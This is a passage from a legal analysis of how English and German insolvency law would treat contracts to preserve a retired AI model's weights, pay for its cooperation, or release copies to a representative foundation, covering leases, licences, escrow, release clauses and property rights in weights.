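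The parties cannot avoid this rank just by calling the promise an exchange. In the original version of the example, the representative's advice costs it 10,000 a year and the storage costs the developer 100,000. An insolvency administrator might argue that nine tenths of the storage is a gift. The representative could answer that advice may be worth far more to a developer than it costs to provide, and a record of what the developer did with the advice would help. A contract that promises to pay for cooperation should state what the developer received and why it was worth the price.

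### Rooms, employees and mandates

Under section 108, leases of land and premises continue after insolvency proceedings open, including those where the insolvent company is the landlord. Storing a file on the developer's server does not create a lease of premises. But if the representative rents a locked room in the developer's data centre and keeps a server there with a copy of the weights, the estate would have to keep providing the room, and any electricity included in the lease, as a priority cost. Space on a shared rack might not count as premises.

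This protection has limits. The representative should not pay years of rent in advance, because under section 110 such a payment generally counts only for the month in which the proceedings open, and for the following month too if they open after the 15th. If the insolvency administrator sells the building, the buyer can end the lease with statutory notice under section 111.

Section 108 also continues contracts under which the insolvent company receives services, including employment contracts. The representative could argue that its whole contract is a service contract, with the advice as the service and the storage as the pay, but a court would more likely see the contract as mainly about storage and apply section 103. Even if the court accepted the argument, section 113 would let the insolvency administrator end the contract on three months' notice expiring at the end of a month, whatever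 term the parties had agreed. The representative would then gain less than four months of storage as a priority cost, worth about 33,000 at most.

The employees' notice period could help in practice, because the engineers who know where the old weights are may still be employed for about three months. That would give the representative time to find the right files and ask for a copy.

Sections 115 and 116 automatically end mandates when the proceedings open. They apply if the insolvent company has engaged somebody to look after its affairs, with or without pay, and the task concerns assets in the estate. A representative that manages the developer's archive of old models, or holds the encryption keys on the developer's behalf, would lose that role at once. The insolvency administrator could not keep the old contract in force, but could sign a new one. Section 117 also ends powers of attorney,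 so a representative authorised to download a model in the developer's name could no longer do so.

Contracts with lawyers and tax advisers usually end in this way, and an insolvency administrator might argue that a contract to advise on a model's interests should too. The representative's best answer is that it looks after the model's interests rather than the developer's, and that its contract is mainly about storage. The representative should avoid agreeing to do tasks for the developer in the same contract.

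Section 115 makes an exception for emergencies. If stopping work would create a risk, the person with the mandate must continue until the insolvency administrator can take over, and the resulting expenses are a priority cost. If a cloud provider is about to delete the only copy of a model, a representative that manages the developer's account could probably rely on this exception to pay the next bill and recover the money. It should tell the administrator immediately, because the exception lasts only until the administrator can act.

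A mandate given by someone other than the developer does not end when the developer becomes insolvent. If donors appoint and pay the representative, it can keep speaking for the model throughout the proceedings, even if its contract with the developer now gives it only a small money claim.

### Land register notices and instalment sales

A buyer of German land can register a priority notice (*Vormerkung*), which secures the claim to become the owner. Under section 106, the insolvency administrator must honour that claim in full. In a case that Jacoby and Weiland describe, a landowner had made an irrevocable offer to sell, and the buyer had registered a notice and paid. The buyer accepted the offer only after the owner's insolvency proceedings had opened, but the Bundesgerichtshof held that the notice protected even this future claim.

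No comparable register exists for model weights, so a notice could not secure a promise to preserve them. It could secure a promise to grant the representative a registered right to use part of a data centre.

Section 107 is more useful, because it covers movable things such as disks. It applies if the company has sold something and given the buyer possession, but keeps ownership until the buyer has paid in full. The buyer can then insist on completing the purchase. The developer could sell the representative a disk containing a model's weights and accept payment in instalments.

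The buyer may not even need physical possession of the disk. Jacoby and Weiland report a Düsseldorf appeal court decision about a car that was still with the seller, who had prepared it for that particular buyer and was looking after it until a registration appointment. The court held that this could be enough. By analogy, a labelled disk that the developer keeps separately for the representative might qualify, but a file on a shared server would not. The representative should still collect the disk promptly, because it is doubtful that the estate would have to store it for 15 years.

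### Licences and the 2005 software ruling

If copyright or another intellectual-property right protects a model's weights, the representative needs a licence to run or copy the model, even when they own the disk it is stored on. Whether any such right protects weights is unsettled.

Licences used to survive the licensor's insolvency in Germany because the courts applied the old bankruptcy law's rule on leases to them, as Metzger and Barudi explain in *Open Source in der Insolvenz* (2009). When the Insolvency Code replaced that law in 1999, it limited the rule to land and premises, which left most licences subject to section 103. A Mannheim court held that a licence ends if the insolvency administrator refuses performance. Metzger and Barudi criticise the court for ignoring the Bundesgerichtshof's 2002 decision that contractual claims survive the opening of insolvency proceedings.

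On 17 November 2005 the Bundesgerichtshof upheld an arrangement that protected a software licensee. According to Jacoby and Weiland, either side could terminate the contract if continuing had become unreasonable, and the right to use the software would then pass to the licensee in return for a one-off payment. When the licensor became insolvent, its insolvency administrator refused performance, and the licensee relied on the clause.

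The court gave two main reasons for letting the licensee keep the right. First, the licensor had already transferred it subject to a condition, and insolvency law treats such a right as existing even if the condition is met only after insolvency proceedings open. Second, the termination clause was valid because it depended on facts that made continuing the contract unreasonable, not on the insolvency or the use of section 103. The court observed that such facts could also arise outside an insolvency.

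A developer could use the same structure for a retired model. It would transfer the weights and the right to use them to the representative now, but the transfer would take effect only if one side terminated the storage contract for good reason and the representative paid, say, 50,000. If the insolvency administrator refused to continue the storage, the representative could terminate the contract, pay the estate and take over the model. The payment should be realistic, because the estate can more easily challenge a transfer made for nothing.

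A conditional transfer of future models would presumably work only for models that exist when the proceedings open. A right to use a model also wouldn't help if the insolvency administrator had already wiped the disks. The developer should therefore give the representative an encrypted copy at the start and arrange for the representative to receive the key when the condition is met.

### The failed section 108a

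The 2005 ruling did not satisfy licensees, because it protected only those with a similar clause. In 2007 the German government proposed a new section 108a. Under the draft, which Metzger and Barudi reproduce, a licence would have continued after the licensor's insolvency. The estate would have had to perform side obligations only where the licensee could not use the right without them. If the agreed fee differed strikingly from the market rate, the insolvency administrator could have demanded an adjustment, and the licensee could then have terminated immediately.

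Leithaus, a lawyer who submitted an opinion on the draft, agreed with its premise that an insolvency administrator could take a licence away under existing law. A speaker at the Bundestag hearing thought that no wording in a licence could prevent this. That view seems too pessimistic given the 2005 ruling. Parliament did not adopt the draft, and a second attempt in 2012 also failed. The Code as amended in July 2024 still has no section 108a.

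The draft would have helped a representative that already had a copy of the weights, because the licence would have continued at little cost to the estate. A representative that could reach the model only through the developer's servers might have argued that hosting was a necessary side obligation. The insolvency administrator could have asked for a market fee, but the fee would presumably have been low for a retired model that nobody wants to buy.

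### Ecosoil and licences that both sides have performed

The Bundesgerichtshof gave licensees another argument in its *Ecosoil* decision of 21 October 2015, about a trade mark licence. Under the decision's guiding principle, as translated in Grünecker's *The German Federal Supreme Court decides over trademark licenses in insolvency proceedings*, a contract to buy a licence is "in general completely fulfilled by both parties" once the licensor has granted the licence and the licensee has paid the price. The insolvency administrator then has no choice under section 103. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Licenses withstand German insolvency proceedings* (2013) reports that a Munich appeal court had already taken this view of irrevocable patent licences in the Qimonda insolvency.

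The main question is therefore whether a licence resembles a sale or a lease. According to the INDat Report (2012), a speaker at a Mannheim symposium suggested that a one-off fee and an irrevocable grant indicate a completed transfer, while regular fees indicate only a contractual permission. A representative should therefore pay a one-off fee for a permanent, irrevocable licence and receive its copy of the weights immediately, because the insolvency administrator could end a licence with an annual fee much more easily.

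Marquardt, in *Der Lizenznehmer in der Insolvenz des Lizenzgebers*, doubts that granting a licence usually completes the licensor's performance, because the licensor must still maintain the right and defend it against others. If handing over a right were enough, a landlord who had handed over the keys would also have finished performing, and section 108 would not be needed to keep leases in force. This is a good objection to treating every licence as a finished contract, but it is weaker for a permanent licence bought for a single price, and Marquardt accepts that contracts resembling sales may be different.

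Marquardt considers exclusive licences safer still. An exclusive licensee can prevent everyone else, including the licensor, from using the right. In economic terms the right therefore already belongs to the licensee, who can keep it out of the estate under section 47. An exclusive licence to a model's weights could stop the estate or a later buyer from using or altering them without the representative's permission, which a mere promise not to retrain cannot do. A developer would be unlikely to grant such a licence for its newest model, but it might for one it has stopped using.

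The representative should keep a purchased licence separate from the storage contract. In May 2026 the appeal court OLG Nürnberg (2026) considered a contract in which a programmer had sold software to a company and agreed to maintain and develop it for a monthly fee. After the buyer became insolvent, the programmer wanted the company that took over the software to pay about six months of fees, at 23,800 euros a month. The lower court had treated the sale as a separate, fully performed contract.

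The appeal court doubted this. The document listed each task with its own price, which suggested to the judges a single contract with several parts, and both sides had good reasons to want the same person to do all the work. The judges thought the claim would fail anyway, because the fees were for future work and not for the software. The programmer withdrew the appeal, so the court never had to decide what section 103 would have meant for the sale.

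Its doubts are still a warning for a representative. If one document contains a permanent licence, 15 years of storage and a duty to advise, an insolvency administrator could argue that the whole contract is unfinished. Separate documents with separate prices would make that argument harder, and each should state that it continues if another ends.

### Free licences and published weights

A free licence is outside section 103 for a different reason. Metzger and Barudi argue that an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and modify software without paying, is closer to a gift than to a mutual contract. The licensor has also done all it promised once it has granted the right, so anyone who obtained the licence before insolvency proceedings opened can keep using the software. They are much better off than someone who was only promised a gift and has a low-ranking claim.

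The insolvency administrator can sometimes recover a completed gift, because section 134 allows challenges to gratuitous transfers made in the four years before the application for insolvency proceedings. Metzger and Barudi think such a challenge would usually fail for open-source software, because companies have sound business reasons for releasing it, such as selling support or benefiting from other people's improvements. The administrator would also have to find and challenge each licensee separately.

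A developer that publishes a model's weights under an open licence therefore gives the model strong protection against deletion. But it also gives up control over who retrains the model and what they use it for, which may be unacceptable if the model is capable or misaligned. A free licence to a single representative is safer in that respect, but the estate has only one licensee to find, and the business reasons for the gift may be harder to show. Such a licence becomes much more secure after four years.

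The licence must also be in place before the proceedings open. After that, the developer can no longer grant rights over its assets. Metzger and Barudi conclude that a new user then needs the insolvency administrator's approval, even if the downloaded copy still contains the old open-source licence. A representative that plans to pass the model on to another foundation should therefore obtain a transferable licence from the start.

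## Clauses that take effect when a company becomes insolvent

Because a liquidator can easily drop a contract, a developer and a representative may try to plan for insolvency in the contract itself, most obviously with a clause such as "on insolvency the weights pass to the representative". English and German law both restrict such clauses. English law has a statutory ban, aimed at suppliers who abandon insolvent customers, and an older judge-made rule against clauses that take assets away from creditors. Under German law, the test is whether a clause undermines the insolvency administrator's choice between performing the contract and refusing to.

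### What section 233B stops a supplier from doing

Before 1986, a British gas or electricity company could refuse to supply an insolvent customer until somebody paid the old bills. The Insolvency Act 1986 ended that practice for utilities, and Parliament extended the rules to IT services in 2015, according to Pinsent Masons' *When UK suppliers must continue to supply insolvent companies*. The *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* added section 233B, which covers most other suppliers of goods and services. The section applies to insolvency procedures that began on or after 26 June 2020, however old the contract is.

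The section is in *Miscellaneous Provisions Applying to Companies Which are Insolvent or in Liquidation*, a part of the 1986 Act. Liquidation, administration, and the appointment of a provisional liquidator or a secured lender's administrative receiver all trigger it. Three rescue procedures also trigger it: a company voluntary arrangement, a short moratorium that leaves the directors in charge, and a court order calling meetings to vote on a restructuring plan. Running out of money does not trigger it, nor does announcing that an English administrator will soon be appointed.

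Once an insolvency procedure starts, a term in a supply contract has no effect if, because of that procedure, the term would end the contract or the supply, let the supplier end either, or make "any other thing" happen. According to DLA Piper's *UK Corporate Insolvency And Governance Act* (2020), the government's explanatory notes give only one example of this last category, a change in payment terms, but the words cover any contractual right triggered by insolvency.

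The section also suspends termination rights that arose before the insolvency procedure began. If the customer missed a payment in March and entered administration in June, a supplier that could have terminated in April but did not must wait until the administration ends. The supplier also may not demand payment of the old debt as a condition of further supply.

A supplier can still end the contract if the liquidator or English administrator agrees, or, in the three rescue procedures, if the company agrees. Otherwise the supplier must persuade a court that continuing would cause it hardship. According to Travers Smith's *Terminating supply contracts on insolvency*, government guidance suggests that hardship means a real risk of the supplier becoming insolvent too, though a court might accept less.

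Under *Insolvency Act 1986, Schedule 4ZZA*, section 233B does not apply if either party is, for example, a bank, an insurer or an investment firm. It also does not apply to loans, guarantees, securities contracts or swaps. A bank can therefore still cancel a developer's credit line if the developer becomes insolvent.

The exemption for forward contracts is oddly wide. It includes contracts to buy property, a service or a right "for a specified price at a future date". A cloud provider that sold a developer computing capacity years in advance might try to rely on the exemption. A court would probably resist that reading, because many ordinary long-term supply contracts would then escape the ban.

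There is little evidence of how well the ban works. For a government evaluation, *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020*, Walton and Jacobs (2022) surveyed insolvency practitioners, the licensed professionals who act as liquidators and English administrators. About 48 percent thought the ban worked fairly or very well at stopping suppliers from withdrawing, and 24 percent thought it did not. They were evenly split on whether it stopped suppliers from demanding extra payments, and more than half did not know whether the hardship exception was effective. Only 23 percent thought they could enforce the ban against a supplier that ignored it, and even they did not think it would be straightforward.

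The government's own review in 2023 found that the Act's permanent measures had been "broadly welcomed" but recommended amending the Act, according to Ashurst's *Government concludes that the permanent Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020 measures*. RPC's *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* (2023) reports that the official body that checks such reviews found the recommendation adequately supported. In Pinsent Masons' experience, court disputes over continued supply are rare, so judges have had few chances to explain what hardship means.

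### The representative as a supplier

Section 233B restrains the insolvent company's suppliers, but it does not make the company perform the contract. In the worked example, the representative has to advise the developer for 20 years. Advice is a service, so a court could well treat the representative as a supplier. The representative would then have to keep advising after the developer entered administration, while the English administrator could stop paying for storage in the first week and leave the representative with an unsecured claim.

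If a court saw the 10 million owed for the model's verified cooperation as the price of an earlier supply, the representative could not withhold its advice until the developer paid. A temporary exemption for small suppliers, which would have covered most foundations, ended in 2021. The representative would also find it difficult to show hardship, because the advice costs only 10,000 a year.

Travers Smith points out that a breach repeated after the procedure begins counts as a new one. The representative may therefore still terminate if the developer misses another storage payment and the deed allows termination, but that would also end the promise not to delete the model.

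The words "any other thing" cause a bigger problem. Suppose the deed gives the representative the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy, when the developer becomes insolvent. That clause would probably have no effect, because the deed is also a contract to supply advice to the developer. The duty to advise therefore disadvantages the model here, although it strengthens the representative's position in other respects.

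The parties could put the advice in one contract and the release of the weights in another, under which the representative supplies nothing. Section 233B should then not apply to the release clause, unless a court treated the two documents as one contract. Pinsent Masons considers it unclear how the section applies to an agreement that is only partly for supplying goods or services.

It is also unclear whether the section covers licences. This would matter if the developer needed a licence from the representative to run the model and that licence ended on insolvency. Travers Smith sees arguments both ways. A licence of intellectual property may not be a supply of goods or services, but the licensee's business may depend on it, and Parliament wanted to keep such businesses going. The representative would be safer with a licence that ends if the developer fails to pay for its use after the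 procedure has started.

The freeze on older rights covers only rights to terminate. If the developer's missed payment in March gave the representative the right to collect a copy of the weights, section 233B would not suspend that right in June. The representative might still need the court's permission to sue for the copy during the administration, so it should collect the copy in March.

Travers Smith advises suppliers to include triggers that come before formal insolvency, such as a lower credit rating or a notice that the company intends to appoint an English administrator. A useful trigger for an AI developer might be cash reserves falling below a year of computing bills. The contract would also have to require the developer to report its reserves regularly, so that others would know when the trigger had been met.

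Travers Smith thinks that calling on a parent company's guarantee because the customer has become insolvent might count as "any other thing". The guarantee should therefore be in a separate document and become payable when the customer, here the developer, fails to pay for storage, whether or not it is insolvent.

The rules on suppliers help the model more when they bind the company that hosts its weights. Pinsent Masons lists data storage as an essential supply, a category with slightly different rules. A cloud provider cannot close the account because the developer has entered administration, and it cannot insist on payment of old bills. It can ask the English administrator for a personal guarantee of new charges and stop the service if it does not get one within 14 days. It can also end the contract if new charges remain unpaid for 28 days. The weights are therefore fairly safe from the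 provider as long as someone pays the new charges.

### Escrow when the developer is the supplier

Many businesses that depend on another company's software use software escrow in case that company fails. A neutral agent holds a copy of the source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier becomes insolvent or stops maintaining the product. A developer could deposit a model's weights with an agent on similar terms, and the representative would take the customer's place.

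Section 233B does not protect an insolvent supplier against its customers. If the developer supplies storage to the representative and receives only money in return, the section does not affect the release clause.

An escrow agreement usually has three parties, with the agent supplying a safekeeping service to the developer as well as to the customer. A liquidator could therefore argue that the weights are being released under a supply contract because the developer has become insolvent. The best reply is that the section exists to protect supplies to struggling companies, and releasing a copy interrupts no supply. But the section's wording is wide enough to allow the argument. The parties could avoid it by having the representative alone hire and pay the agent, while the developer promises in a separate deed to deposit the weights.

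Escrow works best if the escrow agent already has everything it needs when the developer becomes insolvent. If a clause requires the developer to hand over the weights only after that point, the agent needs the cooperation of a liquidator, who will probably refuse. An agent that has held a tested copy since the model's release can act without the liquidator's help, although the liquidator could still ask a court to stop it.

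### The anti-deprivation rule and Belmont Park

A release clause that falls outside section 233B must still satisfy the anti-deprivation rule. This rule bars contract terms that remove an asset from a company's estate because the company has become insolvent, if that would leave less for its creditors. The rule is much older than the statutory ban and applies to both customers and suppliers.

In *Ex parte Mackay* (1873), an inventor sold a patent for royalties and then borrowed money from the buyer. They agreed that the buyer could keep half the royalties to repay the loan, and all of them if the inventor went bankrupt. The court upheld the buyer's right to half the royalties, which applied from the start, but not to the other half, which arose only on bankruptcy.

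The modern authority is *Belmont Park v BNY* (2011), which arose from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Companies set up by Lehman had sold notes to investors and used the money to buy securities, which a trustee held as collateral. Another Lehman company had a swap contract with each of them, under which it received the income from the collateral and paid what the investors were due. If the arrangement ended early, the collateral would normally go first to the swap company. But if the swap company had defaulted, for example by becoming insolvent, the investors came first. The swap company argued that this change in the order of payment deprived its creditors of an asset.

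The Supreme Court upheld the clause. In the leading judgment, Lord Collins thought the rule should not defeat a commercial transaction made in good faith unless one of its main purposes was to deprive a party of its property on insolvency. Nobody had suggested that the parties designed these transactions to evade insolvency law. It also mattered that the investors' money had paid for the collateral. The rule does not apply if the company loses the asset for a reason other than its insolvency.

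A representative could argue that its clause also has an honest purpose, because the parties wanted to preserve a model and were not trying to cheat creditors. But the developer paid to create the weights, so the comparison with the investors' money fails. The clause also takes effect just when the weights would otherwise go to the creditors.

In the earlier example, the developer's newest model is worth 40 million of the 100 million available to unsecured creditors. If a clause passed the weights to the representative for nothing, the dividend would fall from 20 to 12 percent. A court would almost certainly strike down that clause, however sincerely the parties cared about the model. If the clause instead covered a retired model that nobody wants to buy, the creditors would lose nothing, and a liquidator would have little reason to go to court.

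Unlike the royalties in *Mackay*, model weights can be copied, so the representative can receive a copy while the liquidator keeps the original and sells it. The creditors then lose only if the second copy reduces the sale price. A buyer of the newest model might pay much less if a foundation could run or publish the same model, but an encrypted copy that the foundation may only store should make little difference. A release clause limited to preservation therefore has a better chance of being upheld than one that transfers the model outright.

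Paying for the weights would also help, because the creditors would receive their value in cash. In *Borland's Trustee v Steel* (1901), a company's rules obliged a bankrupt shareholder to sell his shares at a set price. The court upheld them because the price was fair and the same obligation could arise in other situations. By analogy, the representative could have an option to buy a retired model at an independent valuation if the developer becomes insolvent, closes its model archive or changes owner.

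A clause that gives the representative more money than other unsecured creditors fails even if the parties agreed to it in good faith. In *British Eagle* (1975), the House of Lords refused to let an airline clearing system override the rule that creditors of the same rank share equally, although the airlines had set it up for sound business reasons. A clause that, on insolvency, made the whole storage bill of 1.5 million payable to the representative before anyone else was paid would fail for the same reason. The *Belmont Park* approach to good faith applies to clauses that remove assets from the insolvent company, not to the rule that creditors share equally in what remains.

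### Section 119 and the German energy ruling

Section 119 of the German Insolvency Code invalidates agreements that exclude or restrict sections 103 to 118 in advance, including the insolvency administrator's choice whether to perform a contract or refuse. Section 119 does not mention termination clauses, and German lawyers disagreed for years about whether it covered them. Luther's *Termination in the event of insolvency* (2025) sets out both positions. Opponents of these clauses argued that the choice is worthless if the other party can leave before the administrator makes it. Supporters replied that section 119 protects how existing contracts are handled and does not guarantee that a contract will still exist.

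On 15 November 2012 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled on an energy supply contract that ended automatically if the customer applied for insolvency proceedings. The supplier had kept supplying energy under a new contract at a higher price, and the insolvency administrator wanted the difference back. The court held the clause invalid because it excluded in advance any choice to keep the old contract.

The ruling covers only clauses that depend on insolvency. In a passage quoted in Universität Bielefeld's *Lösungsklauseln in der Insolvenz* (2013), the court defined these as clauses triggered by a general halt in payments, an insolvency application or the opening of proceedings. Section 119 normally does not invalidate a clause triggered by late payment or another breach of contract, because such a clause is not directed at the insolvency administrator's choice. A release clause worded "if the developer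 stops paying its debts" therefore depends on insolvency, while one worded "if the developer is 30 days late in paying for the storage of this model" depends on a breach of contract.

In 2016 another panel of the court upheld an insolvency clause in a construction contract. Luther explains that the law already lets a customer cancel building work at any time, so the clause took little away from the insolvency administrator. A representative could use the same reasoning if it owned a disk and paid the developer to look after it. German law lets anyone who deposits a thing for safekeeping ask for it back at any time, so a clause allowing this on insolvency adds nothing. The argument does not work for weights the developer still owns.

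### The October 2022 test

The Bundesgerichtshof gave more general guidance on 27 October 2022, in a case about school buses. The contract, reproduced in Universität Frankfurt's *Lösungsklauseln, Fälle*, let the public authority terminate without notice if the bus company became unable to pay its debts, if anyone applied for insolvency proceedings, or if the company stopped operating. The company applied for insolvency proceedings, and the authority terminated the contract. The insolvency administrator demanded the agreed payments for the rest of the contract's term, less the costs the company had saved.

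Under the court's test, a clause is invalid if three things are true:

- Insolvency alone is enough to end the contract.
- The conditions or the consequences of termination differ from those that statute provides.
- Objectively, the parties had no legitimate reason for the difference when they signed the contract.

The court did not uphold the authority's clause. GvW's *Validity of Insolvency-Based Exit Clauses* (2023) reports that the court sent the case back so that the appeal court could look for a legitimate reason for the clause. One might be that a bus company that has applied for insolvency proceedings is likely to become unreliable, which matters because children still have to get to school. Another might be a lack of insurance cover after an accident.

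The court said that a clause is usually valid if the contract is part of an attempt to rescue the company, or if the law allows a party to end the contract for good cause and insolvency would seriously endanger performance. A clause is invalid if it gives a party that is merely owed money broader rights to leave than statute does, because that party can already withhold its own performance. Even a valid clause does not help a party that uses the insolvency only to get a higher price, or to escape a contract that the insolvency does not endanger.

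The representative's position depends on the promise. Under the promise to pay 10 million, it is owed money, so an insolvency clause would be invalid unless it matched a right to terminate that the law already provides. For storage, it can reasonably argue that the risk is greater than in the bus case, because the authority can replace a missing bus the next morning but nobody can recover a deleted model without another copy. The contract should record this reason, since the court considers what the parties could reasonably expect when they signed.

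The insolvency administrator can fairly reply that an insolvency application does not make a file on a disk any harder to store. The risk of deletion comes mainly from the administrator's own right to refuse performance, and section 119 prohibits clauses meant to defeat that right. The representative would have to point to a separate danger, such as the departure of the engineers who look after the archive.

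Even a legitimate reason to terminate might not be enough, because the representative wants the weights and the court's test covers the consequences of termination as well as its conditions. No statute entitles a customer who terminates a contract to ownership of the other side's assets, so the parties would need a separate justification for transferring the weights. The licensee in the 2005 software case had one, because it paid for the right and its clause did not depend on insolvency.

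Two further limits could affect a representative. According to GvW, the court raised the possibility of a general ban on insolvency clauses in debtor-in-possession proceedings. The managers who made the promise would still run the company in such proceedings, so a release clause might be less necessary. Luther adds that clauses in standard terms must be fair and clear to the other party. This could matter for a foundation that offered the same contract to several developers.

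### When a valid termination is not enough

A party that validly terminates a contract may still lose the financial benefit of doing so. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *IX ZR 249/22* (2023), a customer had hired a metalworking firm for several building projects and terminated the contracts after learning that the firm had applied for insolvency proceedings. The insolvency administrator claimed about €182,000 for work done on two of the projects. The customer wanted to deduct about €383,000 in damages for the extra cost of finishing a different project.

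The court did not allow the deduction, although it treated the termination as valid. The customer had made the deduction possible by terminating after learning of the application. The deduction would have paid one creditor in full from money owed to the estate, while the others received only a dividend. The court could undo that effect and leave the termination in place. It did not decide what would happen if both claims came from the same contract.

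Keeping a representative's purchase of the weights separate from its storage contract can mean that it pays for the weights in full but recovers only part of its damages. Suppose it has agreed to pay €50,000 for a retired model, then terminates the storage contract after an insolvency application and is owed €50,000 in damages. It might have to pay the estate the full €50,000 and claim the damages as an unsecured creditor, receiving €10,000 at a dividend of 20 percent. That may still be a good price for the weights, but the representative needs to have the cash.

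### One clause in both countries

The clause "on insolvency the weights pass to the representative" is likely to fail in both countries if it transfers a valuable model for nothing. Under English law, it would fail because it takes an asset from the creditors, or because it is part of a contract to supply advice. In Germany, it interferes with the insolvency administrator's choice whether to perform the contract. If it is only a promise to transfer the weights later, it also comes too late once proceedings have opened.

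English law is more lenient towards a representative that supplies nothing to the developer. It has no general ban on clauses that customers use against an insolvent supplier, and the anti-deprivation rule mainly concerns value and purpose. In the German bus case, section 119 applied even though the insolvent company was the supplier. A release clause for a nearly worthless model could therefore be valid in England and invalid in Germany, although a German insolvency administrator might release the files anyway. If the developer operates in several countries, the parties must also work out which country's rules apply, a problem that arose in *Pan Ocean*.

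The table assumes that the representative supplies nothing to the developer under the same contract. No court has ruled on any of these clauses.

| Clause | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A valuable model passes free of charge on insolvency | almost certainly void | almost certainly void |
| A retired model with no buyers passes free of charge on insolvency | probably valid | doubtful |
| The representative may buy a retired model at an independent valuation on insolvency | probably valid | doubtful, but stronger with a recorded reason |
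| An escrow agent releases an encrypted copy for storage only, on insolvency | arguable, and stronger if the sale price is unaffected | doubtful |
| An escrow agent releases the same copy if a storage payment is 30 days late | probably valid | probably valid if the 30 days end before proceedings open |

The last clause is the safest in both countries, but they differ in when it can be triggered. During an English administration the contract continues, so a payment missed after the appointment is still a breach and can trigger the release. In Germany, the representative can no longer enforce the storage promise once proceedings open, so the estate does not default by failing to pay. A developer there that pays every storage bill until proceedings open would therefore never trigger the clause.

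The parties could deal with this by adding other early triggers, such as the developer's failure to confirm each month that the files are intact. The check costs almost nothing, and a developer in serious trouble may well forget it. The release would then depend on a broken promise about the model rather than on the developer's insolvency.

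## Keeping assets for an AI outside the insolvent estate

A developer can avoid many of the problems with unfinished contracts and release clauses by handing over money and weights while it is still solvent. A liquidator or a German insolvency administrator may distribute only what the company owns. If the representative owns a disk in the developer's server room, it gets the whole disk back, while a creditor might get 20 percent of a debt. According to the Law Commission's report *Digital Assets*, a property right in English law in principle binds everybody, whereas a contractual right binds only the person who took on the duty.

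### Buyers who can hold the estate to a bargain

In *Re Bastable* (1901), a man agreed to sell a leasehold property and took a deposit from the buyer, but went bankrupt before the sale was complete. His trustee in bankruptcy, who does for an individual roughly what a liquidator does for a company, disclaimed the contract of sale but kept the lease, and invited the buyer to claim damages alongside the other creditors. She sued for the property instead and won. The Court of Appeal held that the contract had already given her an interest in the land, and that a trustee could use disclaimer to get rid of burdens but not to take back that interest.

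The rule depends on specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Courts usually grant it for land because they treat every plot as unique. Tanney explains in *Casenote* that a land buyer gains property rights before completion if the contract is specifically enforceable, because equity treats what ought to be done as already done.

The Court of Appeal's *Bristol Alliance Nominee No 1 Ltd & Ors v Bennett & Ors* (2013) extended this reasoning to a company in administration and money in escrow. A|Wear, a fashion retailer, rented a shop in Bristol for £340,000 a year and lost money from the start. In 2010 the landlord accepted a rent based on turnover. It also gained the right to end the lease on six weeks' notice. If it did so, the company would pay £340,000 plus VAT for its release. The company paid the £340,000 to the landlord's solicitors straight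 away. If the landlord never gave notice, the company would get the money back when the lease ran out in 2023.

The landlord gave notice on 1 December 2011. Three weeks later the company entered administration, and its administrators refused to complete the surrender of the lease. The trial judge sided with them. The landlord could recover the shop by forfeiting the lease for unpaid rent, so the judge thought it wanted the court order only to get the escrow money, which it should share with the other creditors.

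Lord Justice Rimer and his two colleagues reversed the decision. The landlord could have forced the company to complete before the administration began, and nothing relevant had changed since. Ordering completion would take nothing from the creditors, because the company had only a chance of getting the £340,000 back. But nobody had put the VAT in escrow, and the landlord accepted that it was only an unsecured creditor for that part.

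The landlord could easily have lost. It argued that the company's refusal had automatically released the money, which Rimer called "obviously wrong". The solicitors could pay only on completion, which required the company's signature or a court order. If the landlord had accepted the refusal and ended the agreement, it would have lost its right to the escrow money and kept only a claim for damages. A representative cannot count on specific performance of a deal about a model. Its escrow agent should therefore pay when independent checkers report that the model cooperated, without needing the developer's signature.

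The solicitors also held the money as stakeholders, not as trustees. A stakeholder owes the money much as a bank owes a deposit, so the representative would bear the risk of the stakeholder's own insolvency, a risk that a trust account avoids.

### Whether anybody can own model weights

*Bastable* helps only if there is property in which the buyer can have an interest. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical things, and rights that the holder can enforce in court, such as debts. Under section 1 of the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a digital thing can be property even if it is neither. The Act does not list what qualifies. The government's factsheet, *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill*, leaves the courts to decide whether each kind of asset, including digital files, qualifies.

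Model weights will probably fail the Law Commission's test for property. The Commission looks for things that are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use necessarily interferes with another's. A bitcoin is rivalrous because two people cannot both spend it, but two people can each run a complete copy of the same model. The Commission concluded that digital files, as currently designed, cannot attract property rights. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission excluded information in general for the same reason.

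In *R v Lakeman* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that gold pieces in the online game RuneScape are property for the purposes of criminal law only, and so can be stolen. The Crown Court had thought them too close to pure information to be property. According to the law firm Wiggin, the defendant had worked for the game's developer and sold gold pieces for £543,123. Vora (2026), in *Three Months On*, explains that the court treated the gold as something that exists among the players and whose value the game's community recognises. That reasoning does not carry over to a model's weights, because a copy of the weights does everything the original does, while a copy of the code behind a gold piece buys nothing in the game.

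Even if a court recognised weights as property, their owner would have fewer remedies than the owner of a physical object. In March 2026 a judge struck out part of a man's claim that his former wife had taken 2,323 bitcoin from him. Vora reports that the man had relied on conversion and trespass to goods, the ordinary claims for interfering with someone's belongings, and that these cover only tangible things. A representative could not use them against somebody who deleted a file.

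The rule on information helps a model in one respect, because an unpaid cloud provider has no automatic lien (a right to keep a customer's property until the customer pays) over the model's weights. Pinsent Masons reports that in 2014 the Court of Appeal rejected a lien claimed by a contractor that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database, holding that a person can control electronic information but cannot possess it. Lewis, in *Virtual possession*, concludes that anyone who stores information for somebody else needs a contractual right to withhold it. A custodian might still have a lien over a physical disk.

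The representative can still own things that give it control of the weights. The parties can make it the owner of the disk as soon as they sign, which is simpler than relying on *Bastable*. It can also hold the contract with the storage provider in its own name. If copyright or database right protects the weights, the developer can transfer or license that right, and a binding agreement to transfer it may give the representative an interest before the formal transfer. But Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* notes that the main UK statutes do not define model weights, so the developer may have no such right to give.

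### What the two payment schemes leave exposed

Under Redwood Research's foundation scheme, the trustees and the model decide together how to spend the money the developer has donated for that model. They might buy computing time so that the model can reflect on its values, give to a cause it favours, or invest the money for later. The model then mainly has to trust the foundation rather than the developer. Redwood Research doubts whether the United States is the best place for such a foundation, and wants some legal recourse if the trustees betray the model's interests.

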